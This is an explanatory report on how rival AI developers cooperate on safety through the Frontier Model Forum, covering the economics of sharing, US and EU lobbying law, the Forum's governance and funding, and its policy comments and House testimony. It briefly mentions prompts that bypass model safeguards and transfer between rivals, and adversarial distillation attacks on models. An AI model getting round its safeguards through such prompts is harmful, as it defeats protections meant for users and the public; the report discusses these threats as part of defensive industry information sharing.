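# Industry forums for AI safety: how rival developers share practices and research, and where sharing ends and lobbying begins

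## Why rival developers form safety bodies, and what counts as lobbying

A developers' forum is a standing body that competing AI companies fund or run for joint work on safety. These companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. They use the forums to publish safety guidance, pay for research and warn one another about threats. The best known forum is the Frontier Model Forum, a US non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its member companies fund it through fees and hold its board seats.

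Competing AI developers have no obvious reason to share anything useful with each other. The line between sharing expertise and influencing the law is also hard to draw, because many of the people who know most about AI models work for the companies the law would bind.

### Four kinds of industry body

Industries have formed several kinds of organisation, which people often confuse. A technical forum pools knowledge and mostly produces best practice, meaning published, voluntary guidance on how to do something well. The Frontier Model Forum is one of these, and it says it does not lobby. A standards organisation adopts a specification by a recognised procedure, so that an outsider can check whether a product complies. For example, the IEEE Standards Association publishes the specifications behind Wi-Fi, which engineers from rival manufacturers help to draft.

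Trade associations exist to advance an industry's commercial interests, and much of their work is lobbying. The Information Technology Industry Council, for example, lobbies in Washington for technology companies. The rarest and strongest kind of industry body is the self-regulatory organisation, which makes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, often under a government agency's supervision. The usual example is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

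A technical forum may do some of a standards organisation's work by drafting guidance that the organisation later adopts. US tax law also classes the Frontier Model Forum as a business league under section 501(c)(6), the same category as trade associations that lobby year-round.

Government safety institutes, by contrast, are public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure their risks. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Until 2025 they were called the US AI Safety Institute and the AI Safety Institute, respectively.

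### Why share with a rival?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) described the basic difficulty four years before the Forum existed. Competition gives each company a reason to develop faster and take less care. If companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, as Askell and colleagues believed many would, they face a collective action problem in which all would be better off if all took more care, but each does better by leaving the care to the others.

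Rival developers may also share out of self-interest, because they face some of the same threats. A prompt that bypasses the safeguards on one company's model may work on a rival's, and a criminal whom one company blocks can open an account with another. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of July 2023, the four founders promised secure channels for sharing information about risks. They also said they would borrow from "responsible disclosure" in cybersecurity, the practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

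Rival developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point by comparison with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A similar AI disaster at one firm could shrink the whole industry and bring on a new "AI winter", a long slump in investment and trust. Careful firms would then suffer for a careless firm's mistake. So, the argument goes, firms need some way of policing each other or sharing what they know.

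Rivals also cooperate to avoid duplicating work, which is a more mundane reason but perhaps the most dependable one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that a lab that hears about another's near miss can avoid repeating it, and that a lab that borrows another's test need not build its own. The paper lists many kinds of possible joint work, including testing one another's models, pooling computing power for safety research, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead thinks well of bodies like the Forum but sees them as suited to general principles and some exchange of information. In Felstead's view, direct deals between two labs could involve closer cooperation, including binding commitments.

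Finally, fear of costly regulation gives companies a commercial reason to take safety seriously, as Felstead concedes. They may hope that visible cooperation will persuade legislators to leave them alone, or that legislators who do act will copy the companies' existing practices, which would be cheaper for them than a rule somebody else invented. The founders openly offered in their announcement to "support and feed into existing government and multilateral initiatives", including the G7's work on AI. Two of the four executives quoted in it, from Google and OpenAI, ran or helped to run "global affairs", the part of a company that deals with governments. There is nothing improper in that, but it means that sharing knowledge and shaping policy were closely linked from the start.

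### An invented example of the obstacle

Companies may not share even when they have good reasons to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names the two usual obstacles: a company can free-ride on what others spend on safety, and it cannot credibly promise to cooperate. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how these work.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each learn something about safety every few months, such as a better way to spot users who want help making a pathogen. A firm that tells its rival loses 2 points, because sharing takes staff time and reveals hints about how its systems work, and the rival gains 5. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

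| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If firms A and B both share, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and only 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. A does better by withholding in both cases, and the same is true for B, so in a single round two sensible firms both withhold and gain nothing.

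The firms can sustain sharing if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm shares until the other withholds, then never shares with it again. Let *d* be how much a firm values the next round relative to this one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). A firm that always shares can expect 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *d*). A firm that withholds gets 5 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 5, meaning *d* is at least 0.4. This threshold equals what a firm loses by sharing divided by what its rival gains, 2/5.

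If legal risk raises the cost of sharing from 2 to 4, each firm still gains when both share, but only by 1, and the threshold for *d* rises to 4/5, or 0.8. Firms that care moderately about the future would have shared at the lower cost but will now stop. The value of *d* depends on both a firm's patience and how likely the next round is to happen, so a firm that expects somebody to win the race within a year or two has a low *d*, however patient its managers are.

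A forum can change two of these numbers. It can make contributions visible by holding regular meetings and keeping some record of who contributed what. The calculation above assumed that B notices at once when A holds something back. If B needs two rounds to notice, A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.63. A forum can also lower the legal cost by settling once, for all its members, what they may safely exchange. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case, under the laws against collusion between competitors, may deter labs from lawful cooperation.

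The example makes forums look more effective than they are in one respect, because "never share with it again" works only if the other firms can shut out one that withholds. They can do that with a members-only warning about a new attack, but not with guidance that anyone can download. The threat of exclusion is therefore likely to encourage private exchange more than the publication of best practice.

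*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a related case, in which two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. When the danger is low, racing is the stable outcome. When it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, but mutual restraint is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A forum could presumably do the most good in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their models can do until release, which is a more serious form of the two-round delay. Their paper is about speed rather than the sharing of findings, so the result supports the logic of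 the example but is not evidence about its numbers.

These calculations leave out benefits to the public. If A's finding, once B has it, also spares the public a harm worth 100, the threshold is still 0.4. Neither firm receives any of that 100, so neither counts it, and they may fail to share the finding because one of them would lose 2. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also cared about losses to society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly models competing labs that each count only their own share of a danger they all face. Even the coordinated outcome it uses as a benchmark for racing leaves out consumers' gains and any catastrophe losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Perfect cooperation among the companies would be best for them, but not necessarily for everyone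 else.

Two firms might also both gain from coordinating on something that does the public no good, such as opposing a bill. This is why people care whether a safety body lobbies.

### What US law counts as lobbying

In ordinary speech, lobbying means trying to influence legislation or official decisions. US federal law has two narrower definitions, one in disclosure law to determine who must register and report, and one in tax law to determine which expenses a business may deduct.

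The U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* of 1995 defines a "lobbying contact" as an oral or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation; federal rules, executive orders or other policy; the running of a federal programme, including the award of contracts; or a nomination that needs the Senate's approval. It defines "lobbying activities" as these contacts plus the work behind them, such as planning, coordination with other people's lobbying, and research intended, at the time it is done, for use in a contact.

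Covered officials include the President, White House staff, senior political appointees, generals and admirals, and members of Congress and their staff, but not most career civil servants. If an engineer from an AI company told a career scientist at CAISI what federal testing policy should contain, that conversation would not normally be a lobbying contact under this Act.

A person becomes a "lobbyist" only by making more than one contact for a client and spending at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities, over any three-month period. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes two lawyers at a firm who serve the same client. One spends 15 percent of that time on lobbying activities and makes some contacts, while the other spends 25 percent and makes none. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm need not register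 for that client, however much it earns from the work. Even if an employee qualifies as a lobbyist, an organisation that uses its own staff need not register unless its lobbying expenses exceed, or are expected to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter.

Then come 19 exceptions to the definition of a contact. Several of them fit the daily work of a technical body very well:

- speeches, articles and other material that is available to the public;
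- testimony to a committee of Congress;
- written information that a covered official has asked for, if the request was specific;
- answers to a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) that invites public comment, if they go to the official named in the notice;
- work on a formal federal advisory committee.

Another exception covers self-regulatory organisations when they talk to their regulator about their regulatory duties, but only in the securities and commodities markets. A self-regulatory body for AI would not be covered unless Congress added an exception for it.

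Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, an exempt communication still counts as a lobbying activity if it supports another communication that is a contact. For example, asking a Senate office about the progress of a bill is exempt, but if the purpose is to prepare next week's pitch, the time spent asking counts towards the 20 percent.

Reilly and Allen (2003) explain in *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities*, a training text for tax officials, that a business league, or 501(c)(6) organization, may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying relates to its purpose. Lobbying may even be its only activity, so a league that stays out of lobbying does so by choice. However, its members cannot deduct the part of their dues spent on lobbying as a business expense. According to the IRS's *Proxy tax* page, the league must either tell members how much that is or pay a tax on the amount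 itself.

The central idea here is "influencing legislation". Under rules the IRS issued in 1995, a lobbying communication is one that goes to a legislator, a legislator's employee or another official who may take part in writing the legislation, and that "refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on that legislation". A follow-up that supports an earlier communication of this kind also counts. The rules cover state legislation, which federal disclosure law leaves out, and specific proposals that nobody has yet introduced as a bill.

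When the tax rules defining lobbying were in draft, some businesses asked for a distinction between influencing legislators and educating them, and some asked for balanced analysis to be exempt. The Treasury and the IRS refused both requests, reasoning that even a balanced or technical analysis of a bill reflects a view on some part of it.

The definition of lobbying in the U.S. Code's *Trade or business expenses* section is much narrower for the executive branch. A regulation is not legislation, so advising an agency on how to write one usually doesn't count as lobbying. The exception is a direct attempt to influence certain senior officials: the President, the Vice President, White House staff, the top two officers of each other agency in the President's Executive Office, and cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies.

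### The European definition

The European Union uses a simpler test. Its *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which governs the EU Transparency Register, covers activities carried out "with the objective of influencing" policy, legislation or the decisions of EU institutions. Its examples include taking part in consultations and hearings, organising conferences, preparing position papers, and carrying out or commissioning research. The definition has no 20 percent threshold and does not exempt activities because they are public.

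The agreement also exempts some contacts, including chance meetings and answers to "direct and specific requests" from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) still listed "spontaneous encounters" as exempt in a talk that November. The agreement makes registration a condition for certain kinds of access rather than forbidding influence, and registered organisations accept a code of conduct.

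### Three activities put to the test

Suppose a technical forum's staff send a legislator a paper on how to test AI models for dangerous knowledge of biology and answer an agency's published request for comment. One of them also phones a legislator privately to urge a vote for a bill. In the last column below, the legislator and the agency are European.

| Activity | US disclosure law | US tax rules | EU register |
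|---|---|---|---|
| Technical paper sent to a legislator | A contact if it concerns federal legislation or policy, unless the paper is public or answers a specific request | Lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it | Covered if the aim is influence, unless it answers a direct and specific request |
| Answer to a request for comment | Exempt | Usually not lobbying | Covered if the aim is influence |
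| Private call urging a vote | A contact | Lobbying | Covered |

The phone call is easy to classify, but a single call does not make anyone a lobbyist under the disclosure law. In one example from the U.S. House of Representatives, an employee spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue and contacts a congressman about it, but her company does not have to register until she contacts him again.

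The IRS and the EU treat responses to requests for comment differently. A forum might send a US agency a complete draft of a rule the agency is writing. In a very similar IRS example, a business proposes detailed rules on licensing day-care providers to the state agency in charge, and this does not count as lobbying. The EU, however, includes contributing to a consultation in its list of lobbying activities. Its exception for "direct and specific" requests would probably not apply, since an open invitation to comment is hardly that.

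The paper is the hard case, because a sentence or two can determine whether it counts as lobbying, as two more IRS examples show. In the first, a taxpayer sends state legislators a summary of a paper on the shortage of capital, with a letter saying they must act to improve the supply. This is not lobbying, because the letter names no particular measure. In the second, a similar paper goes to Congress with a letter urging a cut in the capital gains tax rate, and this is lobbying. By the same reasoning, a forum could send a legislator a paper on why biological testing matters without lobbying under the tax definition. If it added a page on whether the testing clause of a pending bill would work, that would be lobbying, even if the page took no side.

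Whether work counts as lobbying also depends on its purpose. In another example from the IRS, a company studies how a proposed regulation would affect its business and sends the results to the agency. A year later, a similar bill appears in Congress, and the company attaches its old comments to a letter opposing it. The letter is lobbying, but the study is not, because nobody had a bill in mind when doing it. Conversely, Reilly and Allen explain that an organisation that does research to support somebody else's lobbying is itself influencing legislation.

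Why a forum writes a paper matters a good deal when its members employ their own lobbyists. For tax purposes, the forum has not lobbied if it writes a paper for engineers and a member's lobbyist later takes it to Congress, but it has if it wrote the paper for the lobbyist to use there. The paper might be identical in both cases, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether the forum had lobbied.

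## The Frontier Model Forum and its rule against lobbying

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, when American politicians were just starting to think about regulating AI. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited Congress to regulate the industry. Earlier in July, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by the same four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection. Confino (2023) covered the launch for Fortune in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* and described the Forum as a trade organisation that wanted to help craft the new rules. Fortune suggested in the headline that it might be "the first true A.I. lobby".

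The founders of the Frontier Model Forum presented it as a body for technical work on safety, but they did not promise to stay out of lobbying. In the joint announcement that Google published, they set four objectives: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

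The Forum has since dropped the objective about climate and cancer. Its current *Our mission* page lists three mandates, which cover best practices and standards, the science of safety, and information sharing. In 2023 the founders spoke of "a wide range of potential risks", but the Forum now concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

### The missing advisory board

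The founders also promised an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from diverse backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. Ten months later, in May 2024, the Forum was still promising on its *Our purpose* page to set up the board over the coming months. By September 2024, it had reworded the promise on its *Our mission* page, which still used the future tense to describe a "global advisory board" that would include people from academia and civil society.

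That sentence is gone from the current page. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025, names six directors and no advisers. The news items on the Forum's *Publications* page go back to the launch and announce an executive director, two new members and several rounds of grants, but no advisory board. The Forum most likely never set one up.

The board would only have given advice, so its absence does not change who makes the decisions, but it leaves nobody from outside the companies with a standing role in choosing what the Forum works on. Outside experts attend some of its working groups, such as the one on biosafety, but that role is narrower than the board's would have been.

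### Who may join, and who has not

In 2023 the founders limited membership to companies with "frontier models", which they defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that definition excluded every existing model. The Forum now uses a more workable test, which counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released today can therefore qualify even if it is slightly weaker than a competitor's model released eight months ago. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more companies that could contribute.

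Being able to build or deploy such models is only one condition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must also:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review can delay or suspend a release;
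- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

The three-year commitment should make sharing easier to sustain, because members know they will keep dealing with each other. The safety conditions are weaker than they look, because a company only has to show that its process could stop a release, not that it ever has. The page also lists no penalty for a member whose standards later fall.

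Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and no company has joined since. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, still counted six members in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his written testimony to a US House subcommittee that June. Non-members include xAI, which makes the Grok models; the chipmaker Nvidia; Inflection, despite its commitments to the White House; and every Chinese developer.

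The 12-month test probably does not explain the absence of the Chinese companies. Meserole estimated at the hearing that foreign models used to trail the leading American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by four to six, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). A developer six months behind would pass easily. The membership page does not mention nationality either. But one threat members warn each other about is adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against the owner's terms of service. The Forum mostly has foreign developers in mind when it discusses this, so it would be odd for Chinese companies to apply.

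### Who controls it and who pays

Members control the Forum directly. Each voting member appoints one director, according to data from the Forum's first tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' filings. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024 and lists five voting board seats. Meserole apparently held one, and the return classes the other four directors as independent. On this form, that means roughly that they had no financial ties to the Forum itself, so directors appointed by member companies could still qualify.

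Most of the directors named in the December 2025 report have jobs that involve dealing with governments. Anthropic's was its head of global affairs, and Google DeepMind's was its head of frontier policy and public affairs. Meta's was its director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's was its head of national security policy. The other two were Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director from Amazon Web Services whose title refers to AI and machine learning. None of the six had a title that suggests running a safety research team. The Forum does not lobby, but several of the people who oversee it work mainly to influence policy. This doesn't show that they use the Forum to lobby, since policy staff often handle a company's outside commitments, including technical ones.

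Membership fees provide nearly all of the Frontier Model Forum's income. They came to $2 million in the first year, and the Forum reported revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025. Both totals work out to $500,000 per member, with four founders in the first year and six members in the second case, so a flat fee of that size seems likely.

The Forum spent about half of its first year's income, which is unsurprising given that Meserole started in October 2023 and the first employee under him arrived in March 2024. Of the $1.03 million it spent, about $402,000 went on pay and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. The legal fees are high for an organisation with so few staff, but may not be for one whose member companies could raise antitrust concerns by cooperating. Programmes accounted for 55 percent of spending in fiscal 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, and most of the rest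 went on administration.

### The rule and the first tax return

The Frontier Model Forum's published rule takes up half a sentence, which says that the Forum works for the public's benefit and "does not engage in lobbying". The Forum had adopted this wording by September 2024. The page that states the rule does not define lobbying, so readers cannot tell whether the Forum means the narrow legal sense or the ordinary one.

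Meserole explained the rule in his House testimony. As models became more powerful, he wrote, the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" for information about the models' capabilities and risks. He therefore intended to inform the debate without "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". According to a footnote, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation with a policy against lobbying. That status permits lobbying, so the Forum imposed the restriction on itself and could lift it.

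The rule keeps members' fees fully deductible, but the tax advantage is tiny. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, deducting a $500,000 fee saves a company $105,000, and companies of this size are unlikely to design a policy around that amount.

The Forum's first tax return is consistent with the rule but doesn't prove that the Forum kept it. According to the data on Siviq, the Forum answered yes when asked whether its only lobbying expenses were in-house ones totalling $2,000 or less. An organisation that spent nothing would normally give the same answer. The Forum reported no political campaign activity and listed no fees to outside lobbyists. It therefore spent at most $2,000 in its first year on lobbying as tax law defines it. That definition excludes most dealings with government agencies, and the year ended before the Forum produced either of the two documents that offer the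 best evidence on whether it kept the rule.

### The response on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited academia, "industry groups", companies, local governments and anyone else to comment on which "priority actions" a national AI Action Plan should include (Federal Register, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum replied on 14 March, a day before the deadline. The table lists the main statements in its *FMF Response* (2025) in order and shows whether each counts as lobbying in the ordinary sense of trying to influence official decisions.

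| What the Forum wrote, in brief | Kind of statement | An attempt to influence policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The science of AI safety is young, and many questions about testing are open | Description | No |
| The US should keep supporting and investing in measurement, risk management and expertise | Request for support and money | Yes |
| The administration should make sure that the right scientific experts take part | Request about staffing | Yes, mildly |
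| The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the national laboratories are well placed to do this work | Assessment | In effect, since it favours particular agencies |
| Strong US leadership on standards will reduce fragmentation | Prediction | Arguably |
| The government should work more closely with foreign testing bodies such as UK AISI | Request about foreign relations | Yes |
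| Companies' own tests benefit from voluntary evaluations by government experts | Assessment | Arguably, since whether testing should be voluntary is in dispute |
| The government should keep supporting national security testing, including new test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories | Request for a particular kind of facility | Yes |
| It should keep coordinating its security agencies | Request about administration | Yes |

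In five of these sentences, the Forum uses the word "should" to describe what the government ought to do. It closed by hoping that "our recommendations prove useful", and "recommendations" is a fair term for them.

The Forum's response was almost certainly not lobbying in the legal sense. The disclosure act exempts answers to a published request for comment, and the tax rules are mostly about legislation, which an action plan is not. The request for investment came closer to lobbying, because Congress sets budgets, but the Forum named no bill. The tax rules also cover direct attempts to influence the top two officers of an agency in the President's Executive Office, which includes the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The same text might therefore have counted as lobbying if the Forum had addressed it to that office's director personally.

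The response was lobbying in the ordinary sense, though of a gentle kind. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can be considered lobbying. The response also fits poorly with Meserole's own statement about not advocating "specific policy measures", because building test facilities at a named type of laboratory is fairly specific. In the Forum's favour, it asked for nothing that would obviously enrich its members, and better government testing might even inconvenience them.

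The Forum has sent four other public comments to US agencies since 2024, all to NIST or the safety institute that became CAISI.

### The House testimony

Meserole testified on 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that called for, among other things, a voluntary framework to give the government early access to frontier models. Most of the written testimony is descriptive. Meserole argued that the newest models' hacking skills were in line with forecasts from a year earlier, that state-backed hackers and criminals were already using AI, and that small operators of water systems and hospitals had the most to fear. A legislator could use these points to argue for or against almost any bill.

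The tone changes in the part on what to do. After promising not to advocate, Meserole made several recommendations:

- Policymakers "should focus on" getting existing channels to carry information about frontier models, instead of creating entirely new ones.
- Companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under existing antitrust and export control law, with a footnote singling out adversarial distillation.
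- The government should make clear how it will treat sensitive information that companies hand over voluntarily, including when the public could get to see it.
- Measuring cyber capabilities will need continued investment.

The recommendation to use existing channels is the most debatable. Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting institutions from scratch. But one of the channels he listed is the Forum's own, and a legislator who wanted a new public body with legal powers to demand information would have heard a case against it. The request for antitrust guidance also concerns the Forum's own business. Meserole told the subcommittee that, because of antitrust worries, members had been cautious in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

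Federal disclosure law exempts committee testimony, so none of this was a lobbying contact. The tax rules are a harder test because they depend on whether Meserole took a view on specific legislation. He asked for guidance under existing law and named no bill, much like the taxpayer in the IRS's first example about the shortage of capital. Another witness, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, plainly did take such a view when he asked the subcommittee to pass the Securing Open Source Software Act.

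Meserole came closest to lobbying in an answer to Representative Seth Magaziner. Magaziner asked which part of government should vet new models, and mentioned a draft bill that he had heard would give the job to the Commerce Department. According to Hendrix's transcript, Meserole replied that vetting would need real expertise, that the Forum had "really welcomed" the expertise of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and that the Forum had called for such expertise in its response on the Action Plan. He never mentioned the draft or said where the job should go, so his answer probably falls outside the tax definition of lobbying, though a listener could still have taken it as support for choosing Commerce.

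The rule did seem to restrain Meserole elsewhere. When Magaziner also asked whether vetting should be compulsory, Cable said he preferred a voluntary approach, and Meserole took no position. When Representative Vince Fong asked whether the US needed a strategy for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Meserole declined to answer because the Forum works on safety and security. Google, a Forum member, had its own witness on the panel, Sandra Joyce, who praised the executive order, suggested cybersecurity grants for operators of critical infrastructure, and said AI was too important not to regulate.

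Near the end of the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, asked whether antitrust law needed reform. Meserole said that a clearer sense of what companies can and can't do "would be useful". Ogles then invited the witnesses to send him their ideas. If the Forum replied with draft wording for an antitrust exemption, the reply would count as lobbying under tax law, even if nobody had yet introduced a bill. Under disclosure law, the same reply might be exempt because it answered a specific request.

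The testimony is not lobbying under the legal definitions, but part of it is lobbying in the ordinary sense. The disclaimer is accurate for the testimony's long description, but it is accurate for the recommendations only if "specific policy measures" means bills.

### What the members do elsewhere

The companies have no such rule for themselves. According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent around $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia is not in the Forum, so these totals overstate what OpenAI and Anthropic spent.

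The older technology companies spend more. Meta, a Forum member, spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, Semafor). That is almost twice what the Forum takes in from all six members in a year. Companies can also lobby through trade associations. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, for example, all belong to the Information Technology Industry Council.

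Even larger sums have gone into elections. Much of this money passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the total at over $180 million before the 2026 midterms, counting gifts to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The total combines donations from companies and individuals, and an executive's donation does not always reflect company policy.

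The money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, also found that the spending reflected political divisions within the industry.

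The two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of it, or 42 percent, went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for Congress in a Democratic primary, which he lost in June. Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company.

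Members have also disagreed openly about California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic wrote to the governor that month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The Forum could not have taken a position on SB 1047 that satisfied both companies, and it had to keep running working groups that included both.

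### Credible expert or division of labour?

Disagreements like these are the best argument for the rule. Companies whose leaders pay for opposing campaigns can still share what they learn about biological testing if nothing they say there commits them to a position on a bill. If the Forum took positions, its members would first have to agree on them, and it would end up with very bland positions or fewer members. Officials would also have more reason to doubt its technical claims, since the Forum could be using any finding about risk to gain an advantage in negotiations. Meserole's refusal to discuss open-weight models fits this account well.

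The companies have kept some of their shared views out of the Forum. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI that year. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the US, though they differed over its government's role. The Forum would have been the obvious place to launch a joint plan if it were simply the industry's lobby.

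A less flattering explanation is that the rule divides the work, with the Forum providing expertise under a neutral name and the members' lobbyists making the demands. Four of the Forum's six directors work in policy or public affairs, so they are well placed to do both.

Material about distillation moved between the Forum, its members and Congress in 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote about it to a House committee on competition with China, and Google published a report on the subject. On 23 February, Anthropic published an account of distillation attacks, and the Forum released an issue brief on distillation. In June, Meserole told the House subcommittee that no effort to secure critical infrastructure would work without action against distillation. His footnote cites all three companies' documents, including OpenAI's letter to Congress. A legislator could easily have counted the Forum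 and the three companies as four independent sources, although the companies fund the Forum.

The overlap has an innocent explanation, since the companies under attack hold most of the evidence. The dates also don't show that the Forum wrote its brief for a lobbyist to use, a purpose that would turn the research into lobbying under the tax rules. Establishing that purpose would require seeing the emails between the Forum and its members' policy teams.

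Both explanations may be partly right, because the rule restrains the Forum most where its members disagree. The Forum has stayed silent on compulsory vetting and open-weight models, which divide the industry, but has publicly supported antitrust guidance, government testing and the use of existing channels, which all six members presumably accept. Staying neutral between Anthropic and OpenAI is a real achievement, but it doesn't make the Forum neutral between the AI industry and everyone else.

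Fagan told Confino in 2023 that policymakers, not the organisations that approach them, are responsible for preventing undue influence. He said regulators will always know less than the companies about how a model works and will have to use what the companies tell them. The Forum helps a little by publishing its comments and testimony in full, so that anyone can separate the findings from the requests. The advisory board might have helped more, since outsiders on it could have asked why a particular request was included.

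## What the Forum has published and paid for: safety frameworks and the AI Safety Fund

Most of what the Frontier Model Forum produces is guidance for people who build and test AI models, and it has testified to Congress only once. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs (short papers on a single question) and five longer technical reports. All five reports and several of the briefs deal with frontier AI frameworks, the written plans in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

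### From working group to technical report

A guidance document usually starts as a series of expert meetings. In biology, the Forum held regular working group sessions with biosafety experts from its member companies and from outside. They discussed how people might misuse a model, how to test for that, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use. Three briefs drew on these sessions:

- a classification of biological safety tests (December 2024);
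- a scheme for deciding which test results to publish, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private (March 2025);
- a threshold for biological risk (May 2025).

The work on frameworks began with less outside help. Forum staff relied on interviews and workshops with the members' own safety experts for *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024. A brief on what a framework should contain followed in November. In December, the Forum published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* because companies' tests differed in method, purpose and even terminology. It completed the groundwork in February 2025 with *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

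In April 2025 the Forum launched its technical reports, which describe how companies put their safety frameworks into practice. Twelve developers had published frameworks by then, similar in outline but carried out in quite different ways. The Forum wanted practice to become more uniform, so that everyone would know what counted as adequate and outsiders could compare companies' assurances. It also hoped the reports would support formal standards.

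A brief therefore mostly sets out shared terms and records where the members agree, while a technical report collects methods in more detail. Neither is binding, even on the members. The Forum also does not publish which company objected to what, so readers see the agreement but not the arguments behind it.

### What the guidance on frameworks recommends

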